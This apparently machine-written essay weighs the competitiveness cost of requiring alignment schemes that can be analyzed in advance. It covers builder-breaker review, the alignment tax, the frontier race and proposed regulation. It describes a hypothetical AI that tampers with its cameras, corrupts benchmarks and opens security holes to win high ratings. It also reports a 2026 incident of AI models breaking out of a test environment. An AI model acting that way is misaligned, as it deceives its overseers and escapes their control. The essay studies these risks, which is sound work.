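# The competitiveness cost of insisting on analyzable alignment schemes

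## What makes an alignment scheme analyzable, and what makes it competitive

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers intend. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do. An alignment scheme is a procedure for building or training an AI to be aligned.

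Developers can judge an alignment scheme by trying it and seeing what happens. Some researchers also want to argue in advance, from how the scheme works, whether and how it could fail, and they set aside schemes for which nobody can make that argument. They worry that a scheme may pass every test on today's systems and break down soon after systems become able to outsmart people, with little warning and little time to find another. But a scheme simple enough to analyze may be weaker, slower or more expensive than the alternatives. Developers who insist on one could then fall behind developers who don't, and researchers disagree about how much that should count against requiring schemes to be analyzable.

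### A round of builder-breaker review

Christiano applies the standard through builder-breaker review, a kind of game in which a builder proposes a scheme and a breaker looks for a plausible story of how it could go wrong. One person can play both parts, and Christiano's own research consists largely of switching between them.

In one simple scheme that relies on human feedback, the builder proposes an AI that observes the world through cameras and acts on it through motors. Developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after any given sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Once in use, the system searches for the actions whose predicted video would earn the best rating.

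The breaker answers with a story in which the predictive model captures facts about the world that the raters miss. Some plans then gain influence over people or computers in ways that no rater could spot from the video. Such a plan can also tamper with the cameras so that they show fabricated footage. Because this footage can look better than anything that would really happen, the plan gets the top rating and the search selects it.

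The builder may then object that the story makes no sense and ask how the plan would get past the raters. Perhaps it changes some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, and includes a harmless-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. The builder may also ask why tampering would raise the rating. Perhaps the developers asked for a new computing cluster, and the system corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's speed. If there had been a contradiction in these details, the breaker would have needed a new story. There wasn't, so Christiano rejected the scheme and looked for another. He thought this failure likely in the end but far from certain. That was enough to reject the scheme, because a breaker's story only has to be consistent with what people know about the world.

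Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, played many such rounds on a toy version of the problem, in which an AI guards a diamond and the camera may keep showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. They hoped to end with either a training method that nobody could break on paper and that was ready for experiments, or a test case that defeated every method they could think of. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* then opened the game to the public, offering $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals that survived all the existing counterexamples.

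### What "analyzable" asks for

Researchers differ in what they want from an analyzable scheme. Builder-breaker review requires a worst-case argument that, whatever the network learns, the training procedure will not produce a system that works against its developers. This argument is about the procedure, so people can make it without being able to interpret the finished network. It is also not a proof. Christiano hoped at most for a persuasive argument that had survived several years of attempts to break it.

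A different demand is that people can understand the system's parts. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its output, pursues this mostly by taking existing networks apart. According to Christiano and colleagues, interpretability researchers typically work out how present-day models store knowledge and hope to extend that understanding as models improve, whereas a worst-case method has to recover the knowledge however the model stores it. Even after understanding most of one network's parts, people might have no argument about the next one.

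Formal verification, which is stricter than either, requires a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) draws lessons from an experiment in which Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on an algorithmic task. They then wrote several proofs, each giving a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The crudest proof checked every possible input. It gave the tightest guarantee, but it was very long and offered little insight into why the network worked. Shorter proofs drew on the network's structure and explained more, but they guaranteed less.

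ARC concluded that proof is too demanding a standard for large networks. A proof has to bound every possible interaction between parts of the network, including those unrelated to the behavior in question, and the errors accumulate. ARC prefers what it calls heuristic explanations, which start from the assumption that there is no hidden structure until someone points some out, and give a best estimate that later findings can overturn. People reason this way when they treat the digits of π as random and conclude, without a proof, that about a tenth of them are zeros.

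ARC also proposed scoring such explanations in bits, by adding the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once one has it. Its example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. With no explanation, the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the final gate is an OR, which would output TRUE three times in four on random inputs, cuts the total to about 107. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other cuts it to 23, and only this last explanation proves that the output is always TRUE.

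So the difficulty of one kind of analysis is a poor guide to the difficulty of another. Even if proofs about large networks turn out to be hopelessly long, worst-case arguments about how to train them might still be easy to make. Some researchers hope to get several of these properties at once. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry on ARC's current program, describes the hoped-for methods as both "human-legible" and "worst-case certified", which suggests that neither property implies the other.

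### The unaligned benchmark and the alignment tax

Safety alone is easy to achieve. In Christiano's example, a developer avoids building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead. The hard part is limiting what the developer gives up. Researchers measure this loss against the unaligned benchmark, which is the most capable system that someone could build with the same resources and no regard for alignment. A scheme is competitive if it comes close enough to the benchmark in performance, cost and date of arrival that developers would choose it.

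The shortfall is called the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost capability of the aligned system. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Christiano, crediting the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The forum LessWrong describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If it is total, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, so the choice is between unaligned AI and none.

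"Competitive" can mean several things between those extremes. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, called a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it arrives no later, or not much later. Which of these matters depends on the contest:

- If the first project past some threshold can improve its AI explosively and gain a decisive advantage, the date settles it. A system twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build.
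- If AI takes over the world economy gradually, across several decades, the date is mostly irrelevant and the best combination of cost and performance wins.
- If a few powerful factions spend most of a decade outmaneuvering one another, each needs the most capable AI advisers it can get, and their cost matters much less.

Soon after ChatGPT came out, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the tax along similar lines in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is lost capability. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, a model tuned to follow instructions, its scores fell on some question-answering and translation benchmarks. The development tax consists of staff time, computation and payments to human raters. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20 percent of the cost of developing GPT-3, the underlying model. The time-to-deployment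 tax is the wait between having a trained model and having an aligned one, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and three for later models, once the team could reuse its data and code. A tax can also be negative. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, because the larger model had not been trained to help them.

The two lists do not match exactly, because a developer can sometimes reduce one burden by increasing another. Leike suggested expressing a performance tax as the extra computation needed to recover the lost performance. If the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, the tax is 100 percent. In Kokotajlo's terms, that model has regained performance-competitiveness but become less cost-competitive.

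### How small the tax has to be

Christiano's strict criterion is that the share of resources that goes to alignment, counting both research and the overhead of running the system, should fall towards zero as systems become more powerful. If *B* is the amount of resources the unaligned benchmark needs and *A* is the extra amount needed to align it, then *A*/*B* should approach zero as *B* grows, which means that *A* is sublinear in *B*. For example, if *A* grew as the square root of *B*, a benchmark that needed 100 units would need 10 more for alignment, an overhead of 10 percent. The overhead would fall to 1 percent at 10,000 units and 0.1 percent at a million. A constant overhead of 5 percent would fail the test.

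Christiano and colleagues used a looser version in their 2021 work, where a competitive method needs only slightly more computation than the benchmark, and the extra computation ideally grows sublinearly. The flat overhead might pass under that wording.

Leike's examples fall on both sides of the strict line. Most of InstructGPT's development cost did not depend on the size of the model, so its share of the total cost would shrink as models grew. Leike also notes, however, that more capable models will at some point need new alignment techniques, which will bring new development costs. Producing two answers every time, by contrast, doubles the running cost at any model size.

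### Two grounds for rejection

In Christiano's version of the game, one plausible story in which a scheme is unsafe or uncompetitive is enough to defeat it. One round in *Eliciting latent knowledge* concerned only competitiveness. The builder proposed AI assistants that would do science for people and explain the results, so that people would come to understand whatever the AI guarding the diamond understood. Christiano and colleagues granted, for the sake of argument, that the assistants would be honest and safe.

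The breaker replied that gradient descent, the automatic process of small adjustments that trains a neural network, may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than any process of explaining that knowledge to people. For example, a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, could easily take much more computation to train if it also had to explain why a given protein folds as it does. Assistants trained with a competitive amount of computation would then leave people unaware of some ways to tamper with the camera, and the scheme would fail.

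Without the limit on computation, that objection no longer applies. Christiano guessed that the scheme would still not work, but the reasons become harder to state precisely. The Alignment Research Center kept the limit in its contest. Entrants had to assume that people could eventually understand the missing facts, given enough time or AI assistance, but not with the computation available.

Other users of the method leave out competitiveness. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski (2022) presented the game as cooperative, with builder and breaker each guarding against a different kind of error. The builder's argument should use sound reasoning to get from a few explicit, plausible assumptions to a meaningful guarantee of safety. Omitting competitiveness from these criteria was reasonable, since Demski was describing how to reason about safety and was not proposing a system to deploy.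 But a reviewer who used only these criteria could approve a scheme too uncompetitive for any developer to use.

A commenter on the same post made the related complaint that the method has researchers treat one speculative danger after another as decisive, until they are exploring a small and contorted corner of the possible solutions. Demski answered that the builder is free to argue that a danger is unrealistic, and that researchers can return to ideas they set aside. Contorted schemes also seem more likely than simple ones to be expensive, though neither of them was arguing about cost.

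The dispute over competitiveness arises when reviewers drop the cost test or apply it loosely, which is easy to do because measuring cost takes experiments, while showing a safety flaw takes only one coherent story. A reviewer can often tell on paper that a scheme will add some cost, for instance because it forbids a technique that other developers use, but not how much. Even a sound theoretical argument may establish only that the extra cost has some limit, and it matters enormously whether the aligned system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as the benchmark. Reviewers need experiments to find out, and further experiments to see how the overhead changes as systems grow.

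Christiano's demand that the alignment tax be a vanishing share of the total partly avoids the difficulty of estimating the tax, since people can judge "next to nothing" in advance more honestly than "an acceptable amount". A reviewer who relaxes the demand has to estimate the size of the tax, which is rarely possible with pen and paper.

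## The objection that requiring analysis hands the frontier to less careful developers

Suppose a careful developer uses an alignment scheme only if people can work out in advance how it might fail, and its rivals have no such rule. The main objection to this policy is that the careful developer's system will be weaker, later or more expensive, so less careful developers will build the most capable AI. The policy could then make the world more dangerous, even if every scheme it ruled out was risky.

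### The premises

At its strongest, the objection needs six premises, three about technology and three about people:

1. *Technology:* Schemes that people can analyze in advance produce systems that fall well short of the unaligned benchmark.
2. *Technology:* The most capable systems largely determine how things turn out, so a safe but weaker system does little to contain an unsafe and stronger one.
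3. *Technology:* A careful developer using a competitive scheme that nobody can fully analyze still builds a safer system than a careless developer would.
4. *People:* Some capable developers will not insist on analysis.
5. *People:* Customers, investors and governments favor whoever has the more capable system, so a developer that accepts a handicap loses money, staff and influence.
6. *People:* No law or agreement will impose the same handicap on the others in time.

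The objection is that careful developers who insist on analyzable schemes lose the frontier to less careful ones, which makes catastrophe more likely than if they had not insisted.

The objection assumes that a developer's care still helps when its alignment scheme hasn't been analyzed. Someone who expects every unanalyzed scheme to fail once AI can outsmart people has no reason to accept this. They would expect a careful developer at the frontier to produce much the same disaster as a careless one, perhaps a little later, so the world would lose nothing if the careful developer dropped out. The objection is therefore strongest for people who think unanalyzed schemes have a decent chance of working.

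Christiano largely accepts the objection's premises about people. In a 2018 interview, he said that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, a cautious group could keep to its own land and develop AI as slowly as it liked. In reality, groups that advance faster technologically tend to gain a larger share of resources, even without a war. A country ten years ahead of another would probably expand into space first and claim more of what is there. He guessed that without any competition, a problem perhaps a third as large would remain, because most people want nicer things next year and would deploy AI as soon as it was practical.

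People at the leading companies discussed the same pressure openly in 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) collected reactions to the incident. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone held back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, and later said developers might have to pace AI so that society could adapt. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

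ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. The signatories wanted a restraint that would bind their competitors too, which suggests that they saw little use in holding back alone. The petition is also some evidence against the premise that no agreement will come, since some of the people who would have to comply were asking for one. But signing a petition is easy, so it is weak evidence of what a company would give up.

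### How being understandable can make a system weaker

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, expects that restricting systems to things people can understand will make them weaker, perhaps much weaker. Most theoretical alignment proposals try to impose this restriction, while the unaligned benchmark he compares them with does whatever works, whether or not anyone knows how it thinks.

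One such proposal is imitative iterated amplification. A person answers questions with help from copies of the current AI, a new AI learns to imitate the answers, and the person then works with copies of the new one. The answers should improve each round, even though the AI only imitates a person with trusted assistants. But the reasoning behind each answer has to break down into parts that a person can follow. Shlegeris thinks there are probably many concepts that people cannot understand quickly, and perhaps some they cannot understand at all. A system that never uses those concepts will miss the strategies that depend on them.

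If people can learn a concept only slowly, the scheme adds overhead that a developer with enough time and computing power could absorb. If they cannot learn it at all, more computing power would not help with tasks that require the concept, and the alignment tax on those tasks is total.

At most, tools for inspecting a network would supply the best explanation a person could understand for each thing the network does. Where no understandable explanation exists, the tools cannot show that the system is aligned, even if it is. A developer who insisted on an explanation would then reject some safe systems along with the dangerous ones.

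Christiano's example is an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that no person can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up much of what AI could do for them. If they approve, they are back to judging by results, which is tolerable for a machine that might not work but much less so for a plan that could make people lose control of the AI.

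In another of Christiano's stories, developers face the same choice under commercial pressure. An AI learns from a huge number of videos how the physical world behaves. It can predict what a camera will show and what happens out of view, such as which program is running on a computer. These predictions are economically valuable and have no close substitute. But the underlying model came from a long, complicated search that developers cannot divide into pieces for AI assistants to check. Developers who do without the model because they distrust it are no longer competitive, but if they trust it, they may approve a plan in which something off camera tampers with the cameras.

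Shlegeris's argument applies most directly to schemes that require people to follow the system's reasoning. A worst-case argument about a training procedure, of the kind Christiano wants, need not require that, so a ceiling on understandable reasoning does not rule it out. But nobody has such an argument for a system as capable as the benchmark. Shlegeris estimated a chance of about 30 percent that someone will propose a scheme that looks really good and clearly solves most of the problems with current ones before AI matches people at most intellectual work. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah was more pessimistic about a solution that did not rely on any facts learned from experiments. Shah first put the chance at about 10 percent, then raised it to 20, arguing that the same reasoning in 2010 would have underestimated later progress.

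The ceiling might also be high enough not to matter. Some researchers hold the factored cognition hypothesis, which says that people can break any useful thinking into small steps that a person could carry out. If so, a large enough team of people and AI assistants could match the benchmark, and only an overhead would remain. Shlegeris also considered it plausible that advanced AI would learn mostly from human writing and so would think in fairly human concepts, though he noted that many people disagree. Training that rewards a system only for results makes this less likely, because it doesn't reward the system for keeping to concepts that people share.

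A scheme may also achieve less in practice than it could in theory, a shortfall Shlegeris calls the theory-practice gap. Collecting good human feedback is slow and needs constant quality control. The most efficient way to build powerful AI might not suit the scheme. If it turned out to be a simulated evolution of small competing creatures, for example, a trusted assistant might have no way to supervise each step. Some questions about safety may also be too hard to compute. A network could misbehave only when given the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor, so an honest assistant looking for dangerous inputs would never find that one.

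These two shortfalls explain some of the disagreement about what to work on. Researchers who expect AI to keep behaving well in situations people cannot check see mainly practical problems, so they work on implementation. Others think even a perfect implementation of today's proposals would be too weak or unsafe, so they see little point in improving implementation. Shlegeris was closer to the second group because he thought current proposals could not control systems as powerful as the benchmark.

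### Why Christiano requires schemes to be competitive

Christiano insists on analysis but still accepts much of the objection. In 2017 he listed three goals for alignment research. A scheme should be secure, meaning it would hold up even if nature behaved like an adversary, and scalable, meaning it would keep working as the underlying learning became far more powerful. It should also be competitive, and he gave two reasons for this.

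Researchers can rarely judge the size of a competitiveness shortfall in advance, and they can easily be too optimistic when they decide it will probably be acceptable. For a related reason, Christiano wanted schemes to work with a very wide range of AI techniques. A scheme that works with every technique people can foresee has a better chance of working with unforeseen ones.

A developer that adopts an uncompetitive alignment scheme alone will fall behind. If reliable control makes AI less efficient, by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or even from people who would welcome unaligned AI. Governments could require everyone to invest in alignment, but Christiano expected that to be difficult even within one country. It would be harder between countries, because a country that handicapped its own AI industry could lose out to a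 less prudent one. He thought a decision to keep AI below human ability would be unstable for the same reason, since it would last only as long as everyone with access to the technology went along.

Each of these reasons can apply without the other. If a single authority controlled all AI development, it could use an expensive scheme without being overtaken, but it would still need to know the scheme's cost to decide whether the safety was worth it. Conversely, a developer might know the cost exactly and still be unable to use the scheme without falling behind its competitors.

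Neither reason implies that every loss of competitiveness is unacceptable. Christiano expected society to be able and willing to give up some efficiency for reliable alignment. The more it has to give up, the harder it is to get everyone to agree, so he wanted researchers to make that agreement as easy as possible. This version of the objection is therefore stronger against schemes that sacrifice more. An analyzable scheme with a small overhead might need only a modest agreement, while one that severely limits capability might need an agreement that no country could safely accept on trust alone.

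Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long debated these questions with Christiano, doubted that the cost would be small. Dai argued that an AI aligned with complicated human values has to be more complicated than one with a simple goal, and is therefore more expensive to design, maintain and secure. For instance, a human controller at the center of the system gives an attacker someone to manipulate. Developers would also have to work to preserve alignment again whenever they improved the design. These costs would arise even for schemes that nobody could analyze, so only the extra cost of making a scheme analyzable supports the objection.

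### The argument for staying at the frontier

Some developers apply the same premises to their own companies. If the most capable systems matter most, they argue, then careful people have to be where those systems are built, so a careful company should not fall far behind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was founded with safety as a stated purpose, has made this argument in writing several times.

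Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave mostly scientific reasons for working on frontier models. The most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Researchers also need to see how methods change as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the evidence will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic acknowledged that safety research could also speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it did not want "excessive caution" to leave the most safety-conscious researchers working only on systems far behind the frontier. It also wanted an organization that knew how to put new safety research into real products quickly.

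Anthropic's disagreement with people who insist on analysis extends beyond competitiveness. The company doubted that anyone could plan safety methods far in advance, and thought it even harder to predict the safety of future systems from first principles. It thought researchers would have to develop methods by trying them on real models. But it conceded that the worst situations might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, which is close to the reason some researchers give for wanting an argument in advance.

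Christiano distinguishes two jobs that safety researchers do, which narrows the case for a frontier company. They work out how to build aligned AI, and they make sure that a particular project follows what people have worked out. In his view, the research requires good expertise in machine learning but not working at the very front of the field, while influencing a project requires being inside it. He hoped that safety researchers could move to whichever organizations came close to building dangerous AI, without having to pick them years ahead.

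If that worked, careful people could influence the frontier without owning a frontier company. A slower organization could insist on analyzable schemes, train people to understand them, and send those people where they were needed. This would depend on the leading companies wanting to hire them and listening to their advice. Christiano was hopeful about the hiring because he expected demand for safety researchers to rise as the danger came closer. But a company that has just taken the lead by being less careful may not listen to advice to slow down.

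In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the latest restatement of Anthropic's position, its chief executive Amodei (2026) describes the company's course as a middle way. He argues that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has tried to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others compete on safety too, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He now thinks this is not enough, and that the industry must also improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

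ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic committed on its own to only one of the essay's three steps, which was to give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, similar to what its employees have. Such access takes some effort and exposes the company to criticism, but it need not make a model less capable. Anthropic would fall behind, however, if it slowed down and others did not. In June, the company had said that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

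Anthropic's IPO prospectus offers similar evidence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the company would not pace the frontier by itself. On his reading, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, a Straits Times analysis of the prospectus, describes a paradox at the center of the company's case. Anthropic says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, but more powerful AI is also more likely to act in unexpected or dangerous ways.

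Some people doubt this argument, or doubt that the companies act on it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call in June was genuine, and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because it seemed more cautious, left the industry in September 2026 and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon's charge challenges the premise that a careful developer makes a difference, because keeping such a company at the frontier adds little safety if it behaves much like the others.

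Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. A company that stayed at the frontier for safety would do many of the same things as one that stayed for profit, so Anthropic's presence there is weak evidence of its reasons. Its statements are better evidence for the premise that leading companies are unwilling to accept a large handicap alone, but they don't show that a small one would be ruinous. In 2023, Anthropic objected to being *far* behind the frontier, which doesn't rule out a developer being somewhat behind.

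The calls for pacing also address a different problem from the one Shlegeris described. If every company slowed down, each would have more time to make its systems safe, including time to develop an analyzable scheme. The extra time could make up for a scheme that takes longer to build, but not for a permanent limit on what the finished system can do. If the scheme imposed such a limit, companies that resumed the race after a pause would have the same reason as before to drop it.

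### Searching for a guarantee that may never come

Shah has raised another worry about Christiano's 2017 requirements, which would apply even to a developer with no rivals. Christiano proposed to aim for a scheme that people know to be sufficient for good outcomes, and to relax the requirements only if researchers found a fundamental obstacle. Shah doubted that researchers would recognize when to relax them. They might spend several years looking for a way to make AI provably robust without either finding one or learning that none exists. Meanwhile, any system that developers actually trained might have been robust enough never to fail catastrophically. Most of the research would then have been useless, and a developer who had waited for it would have gained nothing from the delay.

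Shah was pessimistic because he doubted conceptual thinking, which seemed to be the main way to find a fundamental obstacle. He was less sure of this part of his view, since conceptual thinking has occasionally been very important.

When developers have rivals, the objection to requiring analysis is stronger if an unanalyzed scheme could still be safe. Shah later explained why he considered that plausible. There are a great many exotic circumstances, such as nuclear war, time travel or a general decision to give up democracy. An AI might behave badly in some of them, but those may not be the ones that arise. Developers might also notice that conditions were changing and retrain the system in time.

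Another commenter objected that powerful AI would itself create exotic circumstances, and that its most valuable work would probably take place in them. Shah agreed that AI would create some. But he argued that an AI could cause a catastrophe in them only if its abilities carried over, and that whatever made them carry over might make its goals carry over too. He claimed only that this was plausible, and saw no strong reason to expect either outcome. Builder-breaker review would reject a scheme given that uncertainty, because a plausible failure is enough to defeat it. Shah and Christiano could therefore agree about what might happen and still disagree about whether a developer should go ahead.

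Christiano replies to the worry about wasted years that failure would be informative. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a scheme that survives every plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. If the search failed, he thought it would probably still produce a "consolation prize" of some hard cases, simple situations in which serious misalignment seems inevitable. Knowing why the requirements were impossible would help researchers direct less ambitious work and help people prepare for a future without a fully satisfactory solution. Christiano argued that if the problem needs a drastic political response, people should want to learn that early, when the finding could still persuade them to coordinate.

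Christiano expected a clear answer one way or the other because researchers in mathematics and computer science tend either to solve a theoretical problem or to understand why they can't. Even for the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, researchers have found reasons why it is so hard to settle. Christiano also wanted theory and experiments to proceed in parallel, in part because he saw perhaps an even chance that no major theoretical insight was coming and only experimental work would matter.

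The reply makes a good case for doing the research, but a weaker one for refusing to use anything else until the research succeeds. In Shah's scenario, the search produces neither a scheme nor an obstacle, and Christiano's answer is mainly that this outcome is uncommon in theoretical work. He was optimistic about alignment partly because he had a strong intuition that people who knew what they were doing should be able to avoid serious misalignment. But he acknowledged that the imprecise statement of the problem is a big reason to be more skeptical about alignment than about other theoretical problems. Reviewers in the builder-breaker process have to judge whether a story is plausible instead of checking a counterexample as they could in mathematics.

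Dai argued that a clear obstacle is unlikely to turn up. Efficient aligned AI systems almost certainly exist among all possible designs, so nobody is likely to prove that building one is impossible. An impossibility result would cover at most a few of the vast number of approaches. Building an aligned system may instead take far more time and resources than building an unaligned one, for many messy reasons.

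A clear hard case would show that a scheme can fail, but not how likely it is to fail in the systems people are about to build. If a rival is about to release a more capable system, the developer has to weigh that likelihood against the danger of falling behind. Christiano's method does not estimate the likelihood, and it sets no deadline for a developer to stop looking for a better scheme and use the best one available.

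## The view that every developer should be made to bear the cost

A careful developer loses its place at the frontier only if its rivals are allowed to remain less careful. Some people who expect safe AI to be slower and more expensive therefore want to bind every developer to the same terms, through national laws and international agreements. They accept that this burden is heavy. The objection's last premise is that nobody will impose it on everyone in time, and they hope to make that premise false.

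### Yudkowsky's estimate of the delay

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on alignment theory for about two decades and now campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He estimated how much time the extra care would add by comparing two projects with similar computing power and the same ideas about how to build AI. One takes every shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can, but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25 percent.

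Yudkowsky held that the careful project would ordinarily take at least 50 percent longer than the reckless one, or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project needs one year, the careful one needs at least 18 months. Once the reckless project needs more than four years, the two-year figure applies, so if it needs ten years, the careful one needs at least twelve. The estimate assumes only a 25 percent chance of success, so even a careful project that will probably fail needs this much extra time.

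He drew the estimate from other kinds of engineering. Most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at about a hundred times the usual cost per line. The makers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, had to keep their code smaller than Linux's, and he guessed that approving each function took them well over 50 percent more time. Surgeons could work much faster if it were acceptable for a tenth of their patients to die.

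Developers who don't know which part of an AI is closest to failing have to strengthen every part, which adds to the cost. Roman builders had a similar problem. They could not calculate what was just strong enough, so some of their bridges have stood for two thousand years, probably much longer than anyone required.

Much of the extra time would come from what developers give up. They could let the AI improve only the small parts of itself that nobody vitally needs to understand, and would have to build the rest themselves. They could not simply use an enormous neural network for a component they needed to trust. They might not rent computers from a cloud company. They would also have more to build, such as monitoring tools and a separate AI, trained on different data, to inspect the main one. People would have to approve major actions, which would limit how fast the system could work, and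 before deployment they would ask it to predict what would happen. After a surprise, the team would stop and investigate instead of trying patches until the system ran again.

These comparisons are good evidence that reliability takes time, but weaker evidence about the cost of analysis. NASA achieved much of its reliability through repeated reviews, which a developer could also apply to a scheme that nobody can analyze. Yudkowsky also wrote before large language models dominated the field. Today's frontier systems consist almost entirely of enormous neural networks, so a rule against using one in any trusted component could cost far more than 50 percent. Leike's estimate for InstructGPT was much lower, but that model was too weak to need most of these precautions.

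Yudkowsky thought people resisted his estimate because they pictured a project in which everything goes well. He recalled an experiment in which students' average-case forecasts matched their best-case forecasts, and the real outcomes were slightly worse than their worst-case forecasts.

### Building AI without understanding it

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, MIRI's Nate Soares explains why the less careful project should be ahead by default. He argues that AI researchers once hoped to develop a theory of how minds work, but most have given up because training huge networks on huge amounts of data works better. The fastest way to build more capable AI therefore reveals little about how it thinks.

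Soares also expects that understanding these networks would make things worse at first. Researchers would find a mess of hacks and coincidences, and whatever helped them aim the system would also help them make it more efficient. He guesses that the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in alignment. If he is right, a developer that publishes an analyzable scheme may help rivals who take the insights and ignore the safety work. Soares therefore prefers a complete stop to a pause for more alignment research.

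Soares's fallback is to make AI a science again. Developers would ask for a license to increase a system's capabilities only when they understood the system in full detail, could justify the increase, and could explain why it would not be catastrophic. This comes close to a legal requirement for analyzable schemes. Soares thinks regulators could run the licensing, with difficulty, if several research teams had shown deep understanding and had competing theories to compare. He expects that regulators today would hear that a model rarely says bad words or has passed a test for deception, and would have no way to tell a real solution from a fake one.

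A commenter on the post doubted that understanding can come before capability. The commenter argued that the Wright brothers spent years improving gliders and found much of the published aerodynamics to be wrong. They solved steering quickly once they had a glider good enough to practice on. Banning better aircraft until someone had solved steering might have delayed the solution. The argument counts against a halt on all experiments, but much less against one that lets researchers study existing systems.

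In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and others argued that frontier developers should have to prove that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has added that developers who cannot prove this because they don't understand their own systems should not be exempt, and have a reason not to deploy them. According to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), he points out that the companies themselves say human life may well end if they succeed in building superintelligence.

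The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. A system that nobody understands goes ahead if a regulator has to show that it is dangerous, but waits if the developer has to show that it is safe. Russell's rule would therefore favor analyzable schemes without explicitly requiring them, as long as regulators did not accept a good record in tests as proof of safety.

MIRI wants a worldwide halt. In November 2025 its researchers Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published a draft international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it could be done safely. The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, far below what frontier models already use, and requires monitoring of smaller ones. Owners would have to move all but small collections of AI chips into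 facilities that inspectors can monitor. The draft also restricts research that would make powerful AI possible with less computation. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

### How a costly scheme could help an agreement

Countries could begin MIRI's halt without any alignment scheme, because the limits apply to chips and computation, but they would need one to end it. A halt that lasts until AI is safe has no clear end if nobody can say what counts as safe. Each government would give up benefits for an unknown period and would suspect the others of preparing for the agreement to collapse.

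Suppose researchers find an alignment scheme that people can analyze but that needs 50 percent more computation. No developer would adopt it alone, but the parties to a halt in training could agree to resume only with that scheme, which would give the halt an end condition.

Governments could also calculate how much they would lose by complying. For example, a country with enough chips to train six large models a year might be able to train only four under the scheme. Its government could weigh that loss against the danger, or ask for something in return. It could also estimate what another country would gain by secretly dropping the scheme. As Christiano says, coordination is harder when the competitive disadvantage is larger, so a scheme with a smaller disadvantage would be better for an agreement. But a scheme with a large disadvantage may still be better than none, because governments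 can bargain over a known loss more easily than over an indefinite ban.

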